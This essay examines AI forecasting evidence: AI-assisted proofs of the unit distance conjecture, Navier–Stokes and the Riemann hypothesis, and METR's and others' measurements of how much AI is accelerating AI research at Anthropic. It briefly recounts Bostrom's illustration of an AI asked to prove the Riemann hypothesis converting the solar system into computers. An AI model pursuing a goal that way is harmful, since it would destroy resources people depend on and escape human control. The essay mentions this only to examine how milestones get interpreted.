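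A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and published 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day using several checking programs.

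These three results satisfy the survey's wording to different degrees.

| Result | What people contributed | Solved "without more input from humans"? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, May | Researchers gave the model a collection of Erdős's problems | Yes, although the problem is less famous than the survey's main examples |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Mathematicians launched and directed the agents | Probably, depending on how much direction they gave |
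| Riemann hypothesis, November | Alpöge guided the search throughout | No |

The Navier–Stokes attempt closely resembled the survey question. According to a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, so the agents received a list of problems and solved one of them.

The circumstances make it harder to judge how much the agents achieved by themselves. OpenAI began the attempt after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on Navier–Stokes for almost a year, and had used OpenAI's coding tool, among others. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that its model had not looked up user data, but that the company did not answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on their sessions.

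The Riemann proof would not count in the survey, because Alpöge steered the work. He started with an easier setting, then moved towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude contributed a key suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof would count under the looser wording in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), whose experts forecast when AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. Their median forecast was a 60% chance by 2040.

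The researchers' forecast was off by more than the dates suggest, because they were predicting when the task would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year. If the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 counts, the task was feasible by about September 2025, nine months after the survey in which they put it some 29 years away. No averaging method could explain an error that large.

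### What a proof reveals about other abilities

The survey's predicted date for a mathematical feat was far too late. How much that error should change a forecast of human-level AI depends on why the feat came so early.

One explanation is that AI has acquired a general ability. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights. If insight was the hard part, AI has overcome an obstacle that many people thought would keep it out of every kind of research.

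The unit distance result is good evidence for this. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it a special procedure for searching proofs. Yet the model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant subject, to solve a question about points on a plane. The number theorist Arul Shankar credited it with "original ingenious ideas". Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the result the first produced autonomously by AI that he found exciting in itself.

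Roman Sauer had a similar reaction in October, when OpenAI released 706 results at once. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes a trick he likes to use, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. He found it in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. The AI had recognised where a known technique would work rather than inventing a new one, and mathematicians do much of their best research this way too. A forecaster who thinks human-level AI must be able to invent entirely new concepts should be less impressed than one who thinks research is mostly a matter of combining known ideas skilfully.

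A July 2025 comment by Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), strengthens the case for generality. Litt thought an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was obviously not on the horizon. He suspected that AI struggled with mathematical research for many of the same reasons it struggled with other jobs, including difficulty with long-term planning and consistency, and unclear rewards. If AI has since overcome those obstacles in mathematics, the same progress should help it elsewhere.

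But AI may have got round the obstacles without removing them, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. If each attempt at a proof has probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, ten thousand independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of including a correct proof, and a program like Lean can pick it out. Ten thousand business plans might be just as likely to include an excellent one, but nobody could identify it without trying them. OpenAI's agents worked together, so their attempts were not independent, but they could also recognise success. Automatic checking also helps in training, since a developer can let a model practise on any number of problems and reward only correct answers.

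Alpöge's project is close to a controlled comparison of work with and without an automatic check. His work with Claude produced a flawless 17-million-line proof, which was checked automatically. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that when he tried to produce a version people could read, which had no such check, it grew to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Part of the difference must come from the argument's length, since nobody could explain 17 million lines briefly, but the failure is what one would expect if automatic checking was a large part of why the proof succeeded.

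Mathematicians want explanations as well as proofs. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) describes solving problems as a proxy for deeper goals, such as insight and new concepts. By that standard, results have varied. Thomas Bloom, who helped to explain the unit distance proof, thought mathematicians had learned something new about the subject from it. They learned little from the Navier–Stokes solution, at least at first, according to Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*. Wiblin reports that the philosopher Toby Ord was impressed by the unit distance result but still expected frontier models to make at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation.

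Chess is the standard example of reading too much into a single feat. In 1958, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Two decades later, Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program that could beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing else. People had assumed that a machine would have to play chess the way people do.

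The comparison with chess is only partly fair to the mathematical results, because IBM built Deep Blue for chess, while the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture also writes programs and answers questions about medicine. The comparison fits the forecasters' reasoning better. The researchers surveyed in 2023 assumed that solving a Millennium problem would require nearly every other human ability, and it did not.

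### Turning the proofs into an update

Suppose that in 2024 a forecaster considered how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2026. If human-level AI was coming by 2030, she would have said 40%. If it was much further away, her answer would have depended on whether mathematics was a special case. She gave that an even chance. If mathematics was special, AI might well solve such a problem early, and she would have said 30%. If it required the same abilities as other work, she would have said 2%. The probability of an early solution in a world where human-level AI is far away is then:

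0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16

The likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.16, or 2.5. It would have been 20 if she had been certain that mathematics needed the same abilities as other work, and 1.3 if she had been certain that it needed different ones. Most of the disagreement over what the proofs mean is about this assumption.

The result should also change her view of mathematics. If human-level AI is still far away, the chance that mathematics is special rises from 50% to 94% (0.15 divided by 0.16). Someone who saw the Navier–Stokes proof and kept a late forecast can't also keep believing that mathematical research is much like other intellectual work.

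Later proofs should therefore change her forecast less. Once she thinks mathematics is probably a special case, she should expect AI to prove more famous theorems whether human-level AI is near or far. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis still surprised people. Williams reports that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. But their error was mainly about the speed of progress within mathematics. Alessandro Maria Masullo also wrote a rival 900-page draft proof without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If it is correct, humans had become able to solve the problem at about the same time, which makes AI's success a little less remarkable.

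The ratio also depends on the event being forecast. AI research includes a lot of work with measurable results, such as making a training run cheaper, so the proofs are better evidence about a Superhuman AI Researcher than about the replacement of 99% of remote jobs. Williams raises the possibility that AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Abilities that AI may still lack

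The argument from a missing ability has three premises: human-level AI needs the ability, today's systems don't have it, and adding it will take a long time. All three have to be true for the argument to support a late forecast. Critics most often attack the first, because AI may get the same result in another way, as Deep Blue did in chess.

A forecaster can include this uncertainty in her forecast. Let P be her probability of human-level AI by some date if no essential ability were missing, q the chance that a particular missing ability really is essential, and s the chance that someone supplies it in time. If these are independent, her forecast becomes:

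P × (1 − q + q × s)

With P at 50%, q at 60% and s at 40%, her forecast falls to 32%. The missing ability would rule out an early date only if she were nearly sure both that it is essential and that nobody will supply it soon.

Yann LeCun has long argued that language models don't understand the physical world. In a January 2022 podcast interview, he gave the example of an object resting on a table. Everyone knows that the object moves when someone pushes the table, but he believed that no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. The following year, GPT-4 could answer such questions correctly. The example was a poor test of his main claim, because a model can describe what happens to the object without being able to move it. No robot has yet passed his more demanding test, which is to do chores that a ten-year-old can do without training.

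LeCun also argued in 2023 that errors must accumulate in long answers. If a model has probability e of making a mistake with each word, the chance that n words contain no mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. At one mistake per thousand words, a 10,000-word answer would be entirely correct only about 0.005% of the time. The formula assumes that a model never notices and repairs a mistake. That assumption can fail badly when a program flags each error, as happened with the 17-million-line Riemann proof, but it is less clear how well models correct themselves without such a program.

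For François Chollet, the missing ability is efficient learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a test of skill can't measure intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled with enough practice or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead. Each of his ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Language models did very badly on these puzzles for years, but in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76% within the contest's cost limit and 88% with far more computing power.

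Chollet did not accept that this was AGI. He said AGI would have arrived when nobody could devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This is consistent with his 2019 definition, and his organisation went on to produce harder tests. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score on one of them, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. Each of these tests was informative because Chollet's group published it before AI could pass it. His criterion for AGI is much less useful for forecasting, because it will be met only once human-level AI is already here.

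Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He described one student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He thought the second was likely to have the better career, and that today's models resembled an extreme version of the first. Sutskever expected AI that learns like a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. He gave examples of human learning, such as a teenager learning to drive in about ten hours, but he proposed no scored test, so nobody can yet check whether he was wrong.

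Gary Marcus wrote the most explicit tests. In 2022 he challenged Elon Musk, who expected AGI by 2029, to bet on five tasks:

- follow a film and explain what is going on in it
- answer questions about a novel reliably
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

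Musk's side would win if AI managed at least three by the end of 2029.

AI has probably met the last of these, because GPT-6 Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, although Marcus asked for arbitrary proofs and not a chosen example. Robots have not met the cooking test. The other three depend on how strictly one reads "reliably", and on whether one bug in 10,000 lines is a failure. Marcus's judgement about mathematics was much worse. Todd reports that when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress there in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

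Marcus could reply that the proofs support his case for combining neural networks with symbolic systems, since Lean is a symbolic system and clearly mattered for the Riemann proof. But a general-purpose model produced the unit distance result, and human mathematicians checked the argument.

| Proposed by | Test | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Know that an object moves with the table under it | Met |
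| LeCun | Do household chores a ten-year-old can do untrained | Not met |
| Chollet | Solve ARC's unfamiliar puzzles and games | Met |
| Chollet | No remaining tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI | Not met |
| Sutskever | Learn as efficiently and reliably as a person | No agreed measurement |
| Marcus | Turn written proofs into a checkable form | Probably met |
| Marcus | Cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Not met |

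AI has passed the tests that consist of text, images or games on a screen, but not those that need a body. This pattern is a problem for late forecasts that rely on a missing cognitive ability, because AI keeps passing the tests meant to expose the gap. It is much less of a problem for forecasts about the automation of physical work.

Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, is harder to assess because there is no accepted test for it. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training. It can keep notes and reread them, but a worker who has done a job for six months has skills that she couldn't write down. Patel's biologist, who has to recognise a macrophage on a slide, learned to do so through experience. Better notes and longer memories may turn out to be an adequate substitute for continual learning in many jobs. Coding agents became useful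 in late 2025 without a solution to continual learning, which makes it less likely that programming needs one, but this is weak evidence about laboratory work or management.

### Why transfer learning divided forecasters in 2023

Transfer learning means using what a system learned on one task to perform another. In their November 2023 dialogue, Erdil and Cotra treated it as decisive for their forecasts, while Kokotajlo did not.

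Erdil and Cotra were forecasting the replacement of 99% of fully remote jobs. If skills don't transfer much between jobs, a developer has to collect examples and feedback for each job separately. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of remote job, each needs its own three-month training programme, and AI companies can run 20 programmes at once. Covering them all would take 12 and a half years. If skills transfer so well that only one job in ten needs its own programme, it would take 15 months. Strong transfer would also make success at programming or games much better evidence about other work. Erdil and Cotra therefore had good reason to care more about how well AI handled unfamiliar tasks than about its scores on familiar ones.

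Kokotajlo thought AI had to master only one job, AI research, before the rest could follow quickly. AI companies can train models directly for this job, since they have the code, the experiments and many experts to judge the results. Automated researchers could then discover more efficient ways for AI to learn. On his account, strong transfer could result from automated research and need not come before it.

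Their answers to his scenario partly reflect this. Stage 3, in which a model plays some games decently at the first attempt, is a modest example of transfer. It moved Cotra more than it moved Kokotajlo, but it moved Erdil no more than Kokotajlo, perhaps because decent play at some games falls far short of handling an unfamiliar office job.

Events since then have not settled the argument. The near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 may partly reflect practice on similar games. The rapid improvement on the Remote Labor Index is stronger evidence of transfer, because its projects are so varied. Patel has moved towards Kokotajlo's position and now expects automated researchers to supply the kind of learning that models lack.

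### Writing a milestone before the event

People often decide what a milestone means only after AI reaches it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that AI solving Millennium problems would be "the time to panic". In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he complains of a "shell game" in which people insist that nobody ever doubted AI could do the latest feat, and then name another that would change their minds.

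People who fear AI can reinterpret milestones too. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that the hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. The best-known use of the hypothesis in writing about AI risk is in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI asked to prove it converts the solar system into computers. Bostrom's story illustrates how a harmless goal could lead to disaster. It includes no estimate of how likely an AI that can prove the hypothesis is to be dangerous, so readers can't use it to decide how much the proof should change their views.

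A milestone is much harder to reinterpret if the forecaster writes down certain details beforehand:

- **The task and the help allowed.** Phrases such as "solve" and "substantially assist" can lead to different verdicts on the same proof.
- **The preparation allowed.** The forecaster should say how much practice on similar tasks the AI may have had.
- **The number of attempts.** Companies announce their successes, so the forecaster needs to know how many problems they tried and at what cost.
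- **The judge and the deadline.** Someone without a stake in the answer should decide, and should do so by a fixed date.
- **The probabilities.** The forecaster should say how likely the feat is if the event she is forecasting is near, and how likely it is if the event is far away.

The last item prevents forecasters from changing how much a milestone matters after the fact. Aaronson's colleagues named a feat but gave no probabilities, so each could later decide that it meant a lot or nothing.

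Patel's biologist suggests a milestone for continual learning: by the end of 2028, an AI on general sale will learn to identify macrophages on a laboratory's own slides, with no more corrections than a new technician needs and without its developer retraining it. An independent organisation picks five laboratories that have not shared their slides with any AI company. The AI gets one attempt at each, and biologists compare its labels with the technician's without knowing which are which. It passes if it makes no more errors than the technician in at least four of the five laboratories.

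A forecaster might give this milestone a 70% chance of success if AI is going to replace 99% of remote jobs by 2032, and a 20% chance if it is not. Success would then multiply her odds of that replacement by 3.5, and failure would multiply them by 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38. She should also decide beforehand how three successes out of five would change her forecast, because a near miss is the easiest result for both sides to claim as support.

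## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Every few months, an AI company can measure how much AI speeds up its own research, while a milestone such as the macrophage test provides only one result on one date. The measured speedup is also directly relevant to how good the company's next models will be.

Forecasters track both uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a group of workers, and AI-driven acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up overall AI progress. Coding uplift, for example, is the uplift for programmers. If AI makes a company's programmers twice as fast, the company's models will improve much less than twice as fast, because programming is only part of research and research is only part of what makes models better.

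Some forecasters now prefer measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research to both test scores and sales. These measurements are evidence of deployment in the workplaces where AI should spread most easily. Researchers at AI companies understand the tools, get new models first and need no regulator's permission to use them, so if AI barely helps them, slow adoption can't explain much of that. Faster research also produces better AI, which can speed up research again.

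Coding uplift also has a clearer threshold than time horizon does. The AI Futures Project is not sure that any finite time horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace every programmer at a company. Such an AI would work faster than the programmers and run in many copies, so it should speed up coding at least tenfold.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

AI that makes no difference gives an uplift of 1, so the AI Futures Project extrapolates uplift minus 1, which is the part that AI adds:

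number of doublings = log₂((threshold − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current coding uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and a threshold of 20x for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Uplift should reach 3x in January 2027 and 5x in June 2027, so a forecaster can check the trend well before May 2028.

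The table changes one estimate at a time.

| Estimate changed | Doublings | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 1.04x | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Current uplift is 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 4.2 | February 2029 |
| Threshold is 10x | 3.2 | December 2027 |
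| Threshold is 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The AI Futures Project's full model puts the threshold at 32x in the median case, and Kokotajlo lowered it because AI may do some coding less efficiently than people. Changing the threshold from 10x to 32x moves the date by only nine months. The date depends far more on the current uplift, whose plausible values spread it over more than two and a half years.

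Kokotajlo based the doubling time partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x. The gain above 1x grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings at about two months each. Claude Mythos Preview was well above the long-term trend when it came out, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. He settled on five months because two researchers he respects thought growth was slower. If staff always exaggerate AI's benefit threefold, the estimate of current uplift is wrong, but exaggeration affects the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks.

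### What programmers report and what trials find

In Anthropic's April 2026 survey of its staff, the geometric mean of the reported productivity uplift from AI was 4x. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a 4x uplift means that AI helps the company as much as it would help to have all technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post calls an uplift that large very unlikely. Staff may instead have been reporting how much faster they finish the kinds of task they give to AI.

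METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and tried to measure speed separately from value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but if she would never have spent a week on it, she has gained much less than a week's worth of useful work. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast but producing 1.4x to 2x as much value, depending on how the question was worded.

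Respondents also put their value uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, so the gain above 1x doubled about every seven months. They expected much slower growth over the next year, to only 2.5x by March 2027. Few of them worked at leading AI companies, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judge their productivity, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see the finished work of only two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

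Even a company's survey of its own staff can be weak evidence. Anthropic used one to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

A controlled trial measures the speedup instead of asking people to estimate it. In METR's first trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks between February and June 2025, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took about 20% longer with AI, an uplift of 0.83x. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

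METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, and this time estimated a speedup of between 1.04x and 1.2x. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that these estimates are probably too low, because many developers refused to take part so that they wouldn't have to work without AI, and the people who gain most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse.

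If AI gives half of all developers a speedup of 1.1x and the other half 3x, the average is 2.05x. If four-fifths of the second half refuse to take part in a study, the average among the remaining developers is 1.42x. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

For early 2026, the trials suggest a minimum speedup slightly above 1x, and the staff surveys suggest a maximum of about 4x. Kokotajlo's 2x is a reasonable guess within that range.

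### Estimating uplift from the amount of code

A third approach uses Anthropic's records. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code per day to its software as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who notes that some colleagues disagree with him, worked out what the figure implies for researchers' output. His simplest model is:

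researcher uplift = M^β

M is the factor by which code output has grown, and β is the share of their working time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8x.

Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75x and 2.91x across a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If it can't, researchers will have moved time from coding to other work, so AI must have sped up coding by more than 8x to produce 8x the code in fewer hours, whereas if it can, they will have spent more time coding, and a speed-up of less than 8x is enough.

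The estimate depends more on how valuable the code is. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as long for the same work, the real increase in output is 4.4x, and researcher uplift falls to about 2x. Researchers may also write programs of little value because writing them now takes so little effort. Allowing for such problems, Kwa estimated an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone.

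### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR instead began by measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving, then investigated why. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

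The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and included models Anthropic had not released. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR did not ask to try those models. It did learn when each became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so the unreleased models can be placed on the same timeline as the public ones.

METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

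When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier models scored lower than they should have, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Most of the team concluded, based partly on evidence other than AECI, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which are the kind that benchmarks measure best.

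METR was less certain about what caused the acceleration than about the acceleration itself. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for that share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

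Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and the report states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers move faster.

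Anthropic's own figures were similar. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the models Anthropic had by 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

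### Why 1.7x acceleration is more than 1.7x uplift

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI-driven acceleration is about 2^0.8, or 1.7x, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. This implies a far larger effect on researchers than the 1.4x to 2x that workers reported in METR's survey, even though the numbers are similar.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasons. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find more efficient methods. AI speeds up only the second of these, so methods have to improve much more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of finding methods rises with the square root of labour uplift. Together, these steps give:

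acceleration = (1 − s) + s × √U

U is labour uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up all of the researchers' work, and s is the share of past progress that came from better methods. The formula assumes that computing power keeps growing at its old rate.

| Labour uplift | Acceleration if s = 1/2 | Acceleration if s = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 1.15x | 1.20x |
| 4x | 1.50x | 1.67x |
| 9x | 2.00x | 2.33x |

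A labour uplift of 1.7x therefore speeds up progress by only 15 to 20%. Making progress 1.7x faster takes a labour uplift of about 4x to 6x.

Cotra thinks the uplift at Anthropic must be higher still, because good ideas get harder to find. Companies used to make up for that by hiring more people every year. Researchers are now using up the easy ideas faster, but hiring has not sped up to match, so AI has to help them more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that doubling overall progress requires a 10x uplift, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed outside the office. That is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate and would get in one another's way.

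In October, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 12x on average, close to Cotra's figure. These estimates came from informal Slack polls, and METR gave them little weight. Kwa's July figure of 2.5x is much lower, and better models can explain only part of the gap. Kwa assumed AI helped only with coding, and his method cannot measure help with choosing experiments or interpreting results.

These numbers give a rough check on METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the doubling. If AI caused only 30% of it, AI-driven acceleration would be 2^0.3, or 1.2x, and a labour uplift of about 2x would be enough to produce that. A forecaster who trusts Kwa's method more than staff polls has some reason to think AI's share was smaller than METR guessed.

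### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project had not expected this. In August, even Kokotajlo's model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7x or more by November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimates Kokotajlo had relied on, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

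Lifland and colleagues then estimated when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive by several methods.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
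| Run the full model, keeping only runs with 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. The last method gives the earliest date because, unlike the simple extrapolations, it assumes that more automation will keep speeding up research. Requiring the runs to also match an acceleration of 1.2x in May moves the date later, because it excludes many of the fastest runs.

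The methods mostly agree with each other and with the forecasters' overall view that this will probably happen in 2027, but most rely on measurements or staff reports from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had an unusual cause, several of the dates would be wrong for the same reason.

Cotra argues that change could be even faster because acceleration could compound. Suppose AI now progresses at twice its old rate, and the rate doubles again after every two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The next two years' worth would take one year, the following two would take six months, and the two after that would take three months. Six years' worth of progress would therefore take 21 months, compared with three years at a constant doubled rate. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this kind points to superintelligence within a year.

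The speedup from AI may not compound. If ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, each advance will add less to the pace of research. Two measurements in Kokotajlo's model, 1.2x in May and 1.7x in November, look like rapid growth, but they are only six months apart and the first is a rough estimate.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's scores also began to rise about twice as fast, but not until late 2025. Each company may have had one speed-up from the same training method. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were not good enough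 in 2024 to cause it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. The account would also help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included all developers, since OpenAI's speed-up had already raised the earlier rate.

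A second speed-up at OpenAI would count against nostalgebraist's explanation, because reasoning models can't have caused both. GPT-6.2 Astra caught up with Claude Fable 5.2 on ECI in November, which hints at a second speed-up, but a single model can't establish a new trend.

The shape of Anthropic's own trend is also disputed. Scores for unreleased models kept rising quickly after Mythos Preview, so the trend is unlikely to be a single jump with no lasting change in pace, although the public models alone would fit that explanation. But *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. If so, part of the apparent doubling was a one-off gain, which forecasters shouldn't extend into 2027.

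METR knew that causes other than AI had contributed in late 2025, but it still thought AI caused most of the acceleration a year later. Anthropic removed METR's reasons, so outsiders can't tell how well they answer nostalgebraist.

### How much research AI can do alone

METR attributes the acceleration mainly to AI helping people. It reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life". AI can still help a great deal without contributing good ideas, for example by letting someone program an experiment in an hour instead of two days.

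That limit matters more for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which has to work without any human judgement. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that Narayanan and Kapoor's agents wrote, which is a reason to doubt that AI can do this yet. The need for human judgement also makes Cotra's 10x harder to reach. If researchers used to spend 10% of their time deciding what to try, and AI can't speed that up, their uplift stays below 10x however fast the rest becomes. They might get round the limit by trying many ideas instead of choosing carefully, as the researcher who spoke to METR described.

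Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. AI usually does best on such tasks, so the result may not extend to open-ended research.

### Computing power for experiments

Testing ideas takes experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers more computing power for experiments a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is a separate use of chips. Under Cotra's assumptions, methods improve three times as fast with nine times as much labour if computing power for experiments grows at its old rate. If Anthropic had twice as much computing power for experiments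 as the old trend implied, 4.5 times as much labour would be enough.

Computing power could also limit what happens next. With the square-root rule, raising labour uplift from 10x to 100x still makes methods improve about three times as fast as before. The rule may be too generous, however, because researchers waiting for experiments to finish gain little from thinking faster. If labour and computing power are harder to substitute for each other, a more suitable formula might be:

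speed of finding methods = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / U)

Under this formula, even unlimited labour at most doubles the speed, so overall acceleration can't exceed 1.5x to 1.67x for the values of s in the earlier table. Limits this strict are unlikely if METR is right that AI has already produced an acceleration of about 1.7x, but they remain possible if AI's share is much smaller than 80%. METR reported no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the details of that analysis too.

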